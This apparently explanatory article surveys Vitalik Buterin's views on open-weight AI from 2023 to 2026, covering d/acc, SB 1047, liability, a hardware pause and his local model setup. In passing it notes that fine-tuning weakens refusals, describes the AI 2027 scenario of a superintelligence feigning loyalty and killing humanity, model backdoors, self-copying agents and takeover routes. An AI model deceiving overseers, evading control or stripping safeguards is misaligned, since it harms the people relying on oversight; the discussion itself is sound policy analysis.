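# Vitalik Buterin's views on open-source and open-weight AI models

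## 2023 and 2024: open models as a hedge against concentrated power

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, the world's second-most-valuable blockchain, at 19. (A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers so that no single company or government can rewrite it.) He also writes about artificial intelligence, where he holds two views that rarely go together. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, could wipe out humanity, and that nobody should rush to build it. He also wants people to have AI models they can download and run on their own machines, without relying on any company's servers.

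Buterin's opinion carries weight partly because of his work on Ethereum, where he has spent years trying to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Fortune (2023) reported that by late 2023 his influence had spread well beyond cryptocurrency. His opinion also carries weight because both sides of the AI debate listen to him. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, remarked that one Buterin essay had won approving reposts from both Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants faster AI, and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that does not want AI to move faster.

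### What it means to release a model's weights

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also includes its training code and information about its training data, so that outsiders can study how it was made. Many people, including Buterin, say "open source" when they mean only open weights.

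Companies that keep their weights private and offer access through a hosted service can filter requests, close an abuser's account and fix a fault for every user at once. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this control, because other people hold copies that nobody can recall. Users can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, with a little further training on examples in which the model complies.

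*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, compares the full model to a general-purpose computer, since no manufacturer could build one that can't be used to email a blackmail threat. According to the essay, a hosted service gives users only limited access to the vastly more powerful full model. That explains why open release worries people and also why it appeals to them, since whoever keeps the full model to themselves has a power that their customers lack.

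### The argument of "My techno-optimism"

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on 27 November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress and shortly after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. He starts from a position close to Andreessen's and says he is uneasy about any argument for slowing technology down. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look like small dips in the chart. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He writes that each version of a civilisation's technology solves problems caused by the previous one, but only if people make the effort. Air pollution fell and the ozone layer began to recover because people set out to fix them.

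Buterin argues that AI differs in kind from the telephone or the printing press because it is a new kind of mind. The few precedents for one kind of mind overtaking another, such as humans overtaking monkeys, are discouraging. His case for extinction risk rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, and humans occupy resources and might interfere. Nobody knows how to give a machine a goal of protecting people that would hold up in situations its designers didn't foresee.

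Buterin calls all this speculative. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent on average. The survey shows that researchers take the worry seriously, but it is a poor measure of the risk itself. Buterin's own estimate was about 10 per cent in 2023. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that it had fallen to 8 or 9 per cent, mainly because progress had felt slower than in the year before.

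Buterin wants more for humanity than survival. He asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, and the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which machine Minds run everything and humans live in comfort. He objects that the humans in those novels are pets. He also doesn't expect people to stay in charge by giving orders to machines much cleverer than they are. He compares such a machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a release.

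Buterin's other great fear is of the people who control AI. Past despots could not watch everyone, because they relied on local agents and had limited attention. AI may remove that limit. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin thinks the same leverage could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country. With robot armies, there would be no soldiers to refuse orders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin attributed his own trust in government to growing up in Australia, and Buterin replied that he came from "Mother Russia". Buterin also described how the Russian authorities already let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from camera footage and knock on their doors days or weeks later.

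The standard remedy for the first danger brings on the second. If only one international body may build superintelligence, it has a natural path to becoming a world government. Buterin ran nine small polls asking whether people would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years. The majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The polls, which surveyed social-media users, are some evidence that people distrust a monopoly. They don't show whether people want open release, because they didn't include the option of giving the technology to everyone.

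Buterin's answer is d/acc. The name is a play on effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement to speed up technology in general. The d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and the programme is to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power. It depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so allowed it to have a weak central government and frequent referendums.

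Technology can make defence easier, as mountains do. With faster vaccines, a state has less reason to pursue people who spread disease, and with more secure software, it has less reason to break into private communications in search of hackers. Good defences therefore reduce the harm and the excuse for central control, which is how d/acc is supposed to address both fears. Buterin's list includes air filters, locally made vaccines, cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are, and Community Notes, the Twitter feature that favours corrections that users with opposing politics find helpful.

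He then concedes that none of this yet deals with superintelligence. Opponents of a single global project favour what he calls "polytheistic AI", in which many people and companies run many AIs and none grows much stronger than the rest. Buterin likes the idea but doubts it is stable. Ethereum's developers cut the share of the network running its most popular software from over 70 per cent to under 45, but this took deliberate effort, and superintelligent AIs might leave no time for a similar effort.

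Buterin gave 80,000 Hours a mathematical version of this argument. If every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, but if the growth rate rises with capability, small leads widen. As an illustration, each system's percentage growth rate could be proportional to its capability, with one system starting 10 per cent ahead. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. A sudden breakthrough would be even worse, because whoever made it first could use it to find the next ones.

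Buterin thinks wide distribution may well fail to keep any one AI from dominating when it matters most. This makes it awkward to cite him in support of the most common argument for open weights, which relies on distribution to prevent that dominance.

### Where open models come in

"My techno-optimism" contains little about open AI models beyond one question. Buterin asks whether the public might prefer an agreement that bans extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical AI, combined with "mandating open source for those models that are not banned". His reasons are that compulsory openness would weaken the profit motive and make access more equal. A company that has to give its model away has less to gain from racing to build it, so the mandate is partly a way to slow development.

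The essay's best-known remark about open source concerns merging people with their tools. Buterin hopes this gradual merging can lead to a future that is both superintelligent and human, first through software that works with a person step by step, later through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps mind uploading. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead that work, ahead of closed companies and venture capital funds, because the interfaces would read and write people's thoughts. In the interview he asked who would want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their mind. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that knows its user's secrets, but in 2023 he had not yet made that argument in print.

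It is not settled how far d/acc supports open models. Its emphasis on decentralisation counts in their favour, since people can run a model on a laptop without anyone's permission. Open models are harder to classify as defensive, because a general-purpose model helps whoever uses it, and Buterin admits that some technologies serve both offence and defence. The case for openness therefore depends on what a particular model can do and whether defences are ready when it comes out.

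### If the first mistake is fatal

In the online discussion of the essay, one reader argued that its examples of smog and ozone are no guide to the risk from superintelligent AI. People fixed those problems after living with them for years, but if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix the mistake.

Buterin's writings contain a fair reply to the charge that he relies on trial and error, though the reply concedes part of the objection. He says that superintelligence, unlike smog, might leave no survivors and therefore calls for unique care. Much of d/acc consists of defences that people install before an attack, such as air filtration in ordinary buildings. He also told 80,000 Hours that some sectors might have to slow down, and that one should neither assume this nor rule it out. These points also mean that d/acc is not enough on its own, and that something has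 to hold back the most dangerous systems while the defences are built. The objection is stronger for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw a release that turns out to be a mistake.

Wiblin raised a related objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argues that AI will speed up research in every direction and that even one direction that favours attackers may be enough for catastrophe. Buterin replied that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. His example was that cannons defeated castles, yet it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was more confident about where technology might end up than about how it would get there. He added that better computer security would rule out every disaster that begins with an AI hacking something. That is true, but it does not answer Dai's objection, because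 a disaster could begin in other ways.

The closest he came to addressing misuse of open models in the interview was a thought experiment in which anyone can download an AI that finds every flaw in a program. Both criminals and developers would have it, but developers could run it before publishing their code, so in the long run the code would have no flaws left to exploit. This is a good argument for new software under active maintenance, but a weaker one for an old router that nobody updates.

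The argument is even weaker for the human body, as Wiblin pointed out, because nobody can patch people against a new pathogen. Buterin turned instead to d/acc's physical defences. Earlier in the conversation he had imagined an engineered plague in which each case infects 18 others, and suggested that clean indoor air might cut that to nine or fewer. At nine, the epidemic would still be explosive, so the filters would mainly buy time for a vaccine, which in his scenario goes from genetic sequence to production within days. Neither the filters nor the vaccine pipeline existed on that scale, and Buterin complained that governments had let such work stall. A developer can publish weights in an afternoon, long before the world's buildings could be refitted, and he did not say what should happen in the meantime.

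### Drawing the line at consumer hardware

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that any AI regulation should explicitly exempt models that run locally on realistic consumer hardware. A local model cannot vanish or change overnight because a company has altered its service. Users can give it private data without sending that data anywhere, and can fine-tune it for their own purposes. He argued that all these benefits belong to models small enough to run at home. Few people will run a larger model or have the means to adapt it, so the public loses little if the law treats it more strictly.

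That somewhat understates the value of large open models. A university or a small company can rent the hardware to run one, and several competing hosts pose less risk of monopoly than a single owner. Still, the exemption gave him a position between the two camps, and he said that people working on AI regulation in the British government had responded well to the idea of scale-based rules.

Buterin summarized his whole position in a post on X on 21 May 2024, which ChainCatcher (2024) and CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding* both reported. The first of his three points was that superintelligent AI is very risky, so nobody should rush into it and people should push back against those who try. He wrote "No $7T server farms plz", referring to the sum that Altman reportedly wanted to raise for AI chips.

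The second is that a strong ecosystem of open models on consumer hardware is an important hedge against a future in which a few companies capture most of the value of AI and a few central servers read and mediate most human thought. He added that such models carry a much lower risk of catastrophe than corporate or military AI. That is plausible, but he is comparing small models with the largest projects in the world. The small models are safer because of their size, so the comparison does not show that publishing the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the top capability of its day, would also be safe.

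As Buterin describes them, open models are a hedge because they limit the harm if a few companies dominate AI. A person with a decent model at home would still keep some privacy and independence. Having that model would not stop those companies from building superintelligence, and it depends on somebody with a great deal of money training the model and then giving it away.

His third point is about law. He thought it reasonable in principle to exempt "small" models and regulate "large" ones, but he worried that many of the proposals then in circulation would end up classifying every model as "large". He considered 405 billion parameters too many for consumer hardware and 70 billion manageable, since he was running a model of that size himself. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped home machine can hold, while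 the larger one needs about 200.

He partly acknowledged the opposite problem. As home computers improve and developers fit more ability into the same number of parameters, an exemption for whatever runs at home would eventually cover models that he would now call dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours that, given unlimited time, even a laptop would run a superintelligence, and that any delay only postpones this. If the legal threshold stays fixed instead, it may come to cover ordinary models. Size was a convenient proxy for danger in 2024, but he offered no rule for deciding when it no longer is.

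### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 soon tested the distinction. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and according to an analysis from the California State Assembly, only new legislation could change that threshold. Developers would have to test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and take reasonable care to prevent it.

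Elon Musk backed the bill in August 2024, and Buterin replied to his post. The headline of The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California's AI Safety Bill* (2024) overstates what Buterin said. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* reported that he asked what evidence there was that the authorities would use the bill against open weights. CoinGape seems to have turned that question into a claim that they would. The Shib Daily article does report his concern that the duty of reasonable care might give people who openly wanted to ban open weights a way to do it.

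He liked other parts of the bill. CryptoNewz reported that he favoured its separate category for critical harm, which fits his advice to 80,000 Hours that AI safety should keep its scope narrow so that more people can accept it. His "charitable read" was that the bill aimed to require safety testing and stop the release of models found to have dangerous capabilities. So by the summer of 2024 he was sympathetic to a test that the largest models, including open ones, would have to pass before release.

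The bill's shutdown provision gave Buterin little reason to worry about open weights. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* and the Assembly analysis both explained that developers did not have to shut down copies of an open-weight model in other people's hands. It is harder to say whether the bill's duty of reasonable care justified his worry. A defence of the bill published by Brookings pointed out that existing law already held AI developers to that standard, and that the amended bill let the state's attorney general sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argued that the liability rules would make it difficult or impossible to release future frontier models openly. Both can be right, because a rule that is mild for a company running its own service can still deter one that publishes its weights and must answer for uses it can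 no longer see or stop.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no court ever interpreted it. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the bill too broad. He objected that it held even the most basic functions to stringent standards if a large system performed them, and he asked instead for a law about AI in high-risk settings. He was rejecting size as the test, the part of the approach that Buterin had found reasonable in principle.

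## 2025: limits on the largest systems, wider sharing of the rest

A few months after Newsom's veto, Buterin had also lost faith in SB 1047's way of choosing which models to regulate, though for a different reason. In *d/acc: one year later*, published on 5 January 2025, he wrote that critics had been wrong to call the bill a threat to open source, since even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below its cost threshold. He now objected that the bill suited the technology of one moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million, far below the $100 million threshold. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs from training to the computing they use while answering, which a threshold on training costs doesn't count.

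Buterin returned to regulation because of a criticism from people who work on AI safety. They said there would be time to build defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but if it were three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay and admitted that he had offered little beyond vague appeals not to build risky superintelligence. He then considered which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away. He chose legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

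### Who pays when a model does harm

Under liability rules, people can sue whoever caused them damage. Buterin likes this approach because lawmakers don't have to guess what the next generation of AI will look like. He discusses three groups who might have to pay, and the consequences for someone who publishes weights depend on which group it is.

Buterin thinks making users liable gives the best incentives, because the user decides what the AI does. It would push companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning tools that keep responding to a person's intentions, rather than AI that pursues its own aims. This rule is the easiest on publishers of weights, who would not be liable. It also gives companies less reason to close their models or check their customers' identities, as he fears they would if liability fell further up the supply chain.

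A user held liable may be poor or anonymous, leaving nobody to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is not so small and will want products that don't expose it to lawsuits. That is reasonable for a bank choosing a supplier, but less so for a model anyone can download for free. Its publisher may have no paying customers to lose, and someone who intends harm won't choose a model to avoid being sued.

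Deployers are the companies that run a model as a service for others. A lab that publishes weights and runs no service would again not be liable, while the firms hosting its model would have to take care, which they can do by filtering requests and banning users. But a person who runs the model at home is both user and deployer, so the rule adds nothing in that case. Buterin considers this manageable because he expects the most powerful models to be closed. If they turn out to be open, he says, deployer liability won't be very useful but won't do much harm either. That may be true of the rule, but people harmed by an open frontier model would be able to sue only its users.

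Developer liability does reach the publisher. During the SB 1047 debate, Willison (2024) shared an argument on his blog that the maker of a model can no more guarantee harmless use than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can, and that if the law demanded such a guarantee, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build general-purpose models. Buterin gives the same reply as for deployers and adds that open models come with a "speed-bump", since a user has to fine-tune the model before it will do what its developer disallowed. This is a small obstacle, because it takes little retraining to weaken a model's refusals.

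He also proposes a general principle, a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use part of it, say 20 per cent, for purposes that society chooses. This favours open weights, because a lab that publishes them gives up control and so could escape the tax. However, the lab has complete control until it uploads the weights, and the decision to upload may matter more than anything else it does with the model.

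Buterin's most original idea is to make the owners of equipment liable, rather than the publisher of a model's weights, if an AI takes over the equipment, for example by hacking, while doing something catastrophic. Owners can secure their equipment, which the publisher cannot do for them. The rule may still seem harsh when the owner is, say, a hospital whose computers were broken into. He doesn't want liability everywhere, since small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits.

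He admits that none of this would restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, because no courts would remain. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that AI needs regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. Buterin does not include this intermediate step in his essay, and proposes going directly to a global off switch if liability is too weak.

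### The soft pause

He would support the switch only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. It is meant to provide a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

In the version he describes in most detail, manufacturers would put a trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware. To keep running, the hardware would need weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so a government could not quietly keep its own military's data centres running while everyone else's stood idle, as it could if the pause were only a law. Buterin prefers this to the plan of Leopold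 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then impose limits on China.

The target stops short of 100 per cent so that nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or force small countries to comply. Buterin expects that the inconvenience of going online every week for a signature will discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers. He argues that a 10- to 100-fold reduction in computing power could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it.

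The scheme would take years to prepare, since hardware sold before it began would have no such chip. It would also give each of the three bodies, or anyone who can coerce one of them, the power to halt most of the world's AI. That is a large concession for someone as worried about concentrated power as Buterin, though none of the bodies could use its veto to favour one side.

Buterin titled this part of the essay "Global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", and he says that the pause should exempt consumer hardware. During a pause, people could still publish, copy and modify weights, and any model small enough for a home computer would run as before. A very large open model would stop along with the closed ones, because it too needs a data centre. The pause could therefore delay the next frontier model without affecting the local models that Buterin had called a hedge in May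 2024. He doesn't say that a pause is compatible with the free publication of weights, but this follows from his design. It also follows that the pause would do nothing about a dangerous model that people had already downloaded and could run at home.

He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. He wants that time used to build defences against the main ways he sees an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a super-plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other.

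### The reply to "AI 2027"

Buterin next argued about whether such defences could work. "AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with co-authors including the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and builds a superintelligence that only pretends to be loyal. In the darker of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs cooperate and kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon in 2030.

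Buterin responded in July. He expects AI to take longer, but he accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and objected to its ending. Kokotajlo posted the response on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and replied to it passage by passage in the comments. Buterin thinks the scenario gives the leading AI all the benefits of fast progress and leaves everyone else roughly where they were in 2025. If the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He found it implausible that people in such a world would have no wearable device to protect them from new infections. He claimed only that a biological war with an AI probably wouldn't be a clean annihilation, and conceded that it would still be extremely dangerous.

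Safety therefore depends on those trailing the leader having good AI of their own. Buterin worried about the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one "AI hegemon", align it and make sure it wins the race. He also wrote that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier, and that individuals need AI that runs locally and is explicitly loyal to them. In 2024, he had seen open models as a way to preserve some privacy and independence if a few companies came to dominate. He now gave them a bigger role, as part of how humanity might survive a hostile superintelligence.

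Kokotajlo agreed with him about open source and about the hegemon, though they disagreed widely on the rest. His main doubt was whether a trustworthy second-strongest AI would exist. He expected power to have concentrated by then, and thought that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one would need an AI that really was on humanity's side, and the extra work of making it so would probably delay that company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought that six months mattered less, because an AI takeover and building physical defences would both take years.

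Abram Demski raised a different objection, that the defensive technology in the scenario would itself come from AI. The best AIs would all belong to the hostile coalition, so they could fail to produce the technology that might stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of companies might not help if they all trained their models with similar methods on similar data. The same concern applies to open-weight models, which run independently of their makers once downloaded but keep any flaws they picked up in training.

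Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, asked why nobody had yet built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He suggested that if defence naturally kept up with attack, such an AI should have existed before the problem did. His example is a fair warning against assuming that someone will build the defences, though it doesn't show that they would still be late once AI could build them quickly.

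Buterin's argument is stronger against a single champion than for open weights, because several rival companies with closed models could also supply the second-strongest AI his argument relies on. An open model would help to the extent that it was trustworthy and close enough to the frontier, and Kokotajlo estimates that even six months behind is too far.

### From copyleft to compulsory diffusion

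In the same week, Buterin changed his mind about software licences. A permissive licence such as MIT lets anyone reuse code, even in a closed product. A copyleft licence such as the GPL also allows reuse, but anyone who distributes software built from the code must share its source code on the same terms. Buterin explains in *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft* (2025) that he had chosen permissive licences so that his work would spread as widely as possible. ForkLog reported that he now favoured copyleft because of growing competition and the threat of monopoly. The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025) linked the worry about competition specifically to the crypto industry, where he no longer expected developers to share what they built unless they had to.

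He was writing about code and creative work and didn't extend the argument to AI models. A copyleft licence on model weights could require a company that distributed an improved version to publish it too. It would have much less effect on a company that kept the improved version on its own servers, since the GPL's duty to share begins with distribution. It wouldn't prevent misuse, because a criminal who retrains a model in private distributes nothing and would probably ignore the licence anyway.

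Buterin's September 2025 essay, "The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability", is about whether people can trust the technology they depend on for their health, money and votes. He wants them to be able to check every layer of it, from the chips to the applications. The same concern leads him to favour local AI, but the essay is about devices and their software, and he gives no rule in it for when a lab should publish a model.

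Buterin makes the broadest version of the argument in "Balance of Power" (30 December 2025), which ChainCatcher published in translation. He begins with three things people fear: big business, big government and the big mob. He argues that none of them could take over in the past because large organisations were clumsy, and because their ideas and skills leaked out as people changed jobs or copied products. Automation has now made large organisations easier to manage, and companies can sell software and devices that customers can use but cannot inspect or modify. An organisation with twice a rival's resources might have 2.02 times as much a year later. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he had described leads widening in the same way among AIs.

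His remedy is to force technology to spread. His examples of policies that already do this include the European Union's USB-C standard, China's rules on technology transfer, American efforts to ban non-compete agreements, and copyleft. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with a rate of zero for companies that share their technology. Where governments don't act, developers can build tools that plug into a platform without its owner's permission, such as alternative apps for reading a social network.

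He mentions AI only in passing, for instance when he proposes a browser extension that filters out AI-generated posts, and he doesn't discuss model weights. A hosted chatbot fits his description of a product that people can use but not control, and a lab that published its weights would presumably pay less of his tax. But he didn't write the proposal with dangerous models in mind, and his outline of the tax has no exception for technology that would be dangerous to share.

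Buterin does address the general danger that, as technology spreads, more people will be able to cause a catastrophe. His answer is again d/acc, with defensive technology available to everyone. In January he had criticised supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He warned that if attacking stays easier than defending, there will be a constant risk that a catastrophe happens or that someone poses as a protector and never gives up power. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, objects that d/acc depends on its followers choosing to build only the right kinds of technology, and that incentives often shape culture. Liability and a tax on closed products would change the incentives somewhat, though the tax would reward sharing whether or not the technology is defensive.

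### A model that helps both sides

Suppose a lab is about to publish the weights of a model that finds security holes in software better than any earlier model. Developers and criminals would both have it, and it would be a less perfect version of the AI in Buterin's thought experiment for 80,000 Hours.

"Balance of Power" and the reply to "AI 2027" both favour publishing the model, because they support spreading capability and giving defenders strong AI. Under the liability rules, a criminal who used the model would be responsible, and so might a company that had left its systems open to attack. Whether the lab would also be liable depends on how far developer liability extends, which Buterin leaves vague. The soft pause would not apply, because he reserves it for signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to risk catastrophe, and it could not recall a published model file anyway.

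The d/acc test is whether the model favours defence, and here the answer may change with time. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) predicts that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but that attackers may adopt it sooner. If so, publishing the model could be good over ten years but very bad in the first six months. In his 2025 essays, Buterin doesn't say how much damage in those months would be too much, how many systems should be patched first, or who should judge. These questions would be more urgent for a model that helped design pathogens.

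SB 1047's safety tests, which Buterin was sympathetic to in 2024, would have provided a procedure for deciding which models a lab may release, at least for models above the bill's cost threshold. He proposed no other test in 2025. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz scathingly tells people who want an AI law both to stop catastrophes and to impose no hard restrictions on open models to "pick at most one". Buterin isn't quite in that position, because he accepts limits on computing power, but those limits apply to hardware, and the lab in this example already has its model.

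One compromise would be to give the model to the maintainers of important software first and publish it some months later. This fits well with d/acc and with Buterin's view that restrictions on AI mainly buy time. He didn't propose it in these essays, and he didn't suggest splitting a model's weights across jurisdictions until 2026. By his five-year estimate, holding the weights back would not keep the capability off ordinary laptops for long, so the value of any delay would depend on how much software the maintainers repaired in the meantime.

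## August 2025 to April 2026: local models, human control and the debate with Guillaume Verdon

After arguing in July 2025 that individuals need AI that is loyal to them, Buterin turned to how people should work with it. Much of the industry was building agents, which take a task and carry out many steps without asking for help. In August, Akolkar reported in *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* that Buterin agreed with Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, that more chances for human input make the results better and safer. Buterin was more enthusiastic about open-weight models with good editing tools than about more autonomous systems. He also imagined a brain-computer interface that would show him content as the model generated it, measure his reactions and adjust.

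On 19 February 2026, Buterin responded more bluntly to a developer known as Sigil, who had described an agent that could earn its own money, improve itself and copy itself. "Bro, this is wrong," he wrote, in a post that appears in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which is roughly how much an AI does before a person sees the result and can correct it. He wrote that a longer distance currently produces slop instead of solving useful problems for people, and that it makes an irreversible disaster for humanity more likely once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

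Open weights can shorten that distance, because people who hold a model's weights can stop it, adjust it and inspect it. Stopping it is easy as long as it runs only on its owner's machine. Adjusting it may take some skill and hardware. Inspecting it helps least, since a reader can't tell from a file of 35 billion numbers what the model will do. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin worries about backdoors, hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model so that it serves the developer's interests when triggered. He points out that almost all "open" models are open-weight and not open-source, so users can't look for a backdoor in the training data either.

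Open weights can also lengthen the distance, because a company that hosts a closed model could cut off an agent like Sigil's, but nobody could do that to an agent running on downloaded weights. Open weights give people control over their own copy, but that doesn't help everyone else if the owner wants an unsupervised agent.

Ten days before his reply to Sigil, Buterin had published a plan for combining Ethereum with AI. ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) describes four areas of work. One is private use of AI, through local models and through payments that don't reveal who is using a remote one. Another is verification, in which a local model would propose transactions and check the code behind them, so that its user doesn't have to trust somebody else's website. In principle, people could always check the code themselves, but they don't have time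 to read it all. Buterin also hopes that models can revive ideas such as prediction markets and new voting systems, which limited human attention has held back.

The remaining area is harder to reconcile with his warning about autonomy. Ethereum would let AI agents pay for services, hire each other, put down deposits and build up reputations, so that many separate AIs could work together without one company in charge. All of this would be useful to an agent like Sigil's. The two positions are compatible if people set the agents' tasks and review their work, but a payment system doesn't require them to.

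### What fits on a laptop

In the April post, Buterin describes how he tried to follow his own advice. He feared that people were about to give AI on company servers information about their entire lives, just when encrypted messaging had become normal. He wanted to see how far he could get with local models and files and no servers.

His main model was Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. On a laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip and 24 GB of graphics memory, it produced 90 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. He also tried an AMD laptop and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, each with 128 GB of memory. They ran the same model more slowly but had room for a larger one with 122 billion parameters. He finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to be worth it.

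| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | 24 GB laptop | 128 GB machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 90 tokens a second | 51 to 60 tokens a second |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | too large | 18 to 22 tokens a second |
| 405 billion | about 200 GB | too large | too large |

At four bits (half a byte) each, the model's 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB, which leaves 6.5 GB of the laptop's graphics memory for the text in progress and other overheads. At eight bits each they would need 35 GB and wouldn't fit. Even with compression the fit is tight. Ollama, the program Buterin had been using to run models, couldn't load this one onto his graphics chip, though another program, llama-server, could.

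A model with 405 billion parameters, the size he called too large for consumer hardware in 2024, would still not fit on any of these machines. The 122-billion model fits on two of them but runs at less than half the minimum speed he accepts. So someone with an expensive laptop can comfortably use an open model with a few tens of billions of parameters. Only people who can rent or share bigger hardware can use the largest open models directly.

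Buterin suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop buy one good machine with friends, keep it somewhere with a fixed internet address and connect to it remotely. They would have to trust whoever looks after it, but that may be easier than trusting a large company.

Matching the best hosted services at home would cost far more. In *Conversations-32*, the newsletter writer figue estimates that a local setup comparable to a $2,400-a-year Claude subscription needs about $250,000 of hardware, or $50,000 a year if it lasts five years. This is one person's rough figure, but even if it were five times too high, the hardware would cost about four times as much as the subscription, before electricity.

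### The work he still sent to Claude

Buterin's local model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. It failed at the harder task of writing a cryptographic function in Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum. Buterin asked it several times to fix its mistakes and tried writing the code by hand, then gave up and sent the problem to Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, which solved it on the first attempt.

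He concludes that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most, especially coding and intellectual work. A laptop also could not run an agent that keeps improving a program by itself. Local models do handle transcription, translation, summaries and proofreading well. Many people's most sensitive material is in their messages and recordings, so local models work best on some of the tasks that people have most reason to keep private. They are less useful as a hedge against dominant AI companies, because he still needed one of those companies for the hardest problems.

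For those problems, Buterin wants ways to use a remote model while revealing as little as possible. The local model would first remove private details from the request and decide what to ask the remote one. Cryptographic payments would stop the company from linking two requests to the same customer, and a chain of relays called a mixnet would hide where the requests came from. The company could also run the model on special chips designed to keep even their owner from seeing the data, though he warns that attackers keep finding ways to break them. Computing on encrypted data would be safer still, but it is so slow that anyone who could afford it for a given model could afford to run that model at home.

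All this would protect a user's privacy but leave the user dependent on the company, which could still raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it.

### Security problems in open agent software

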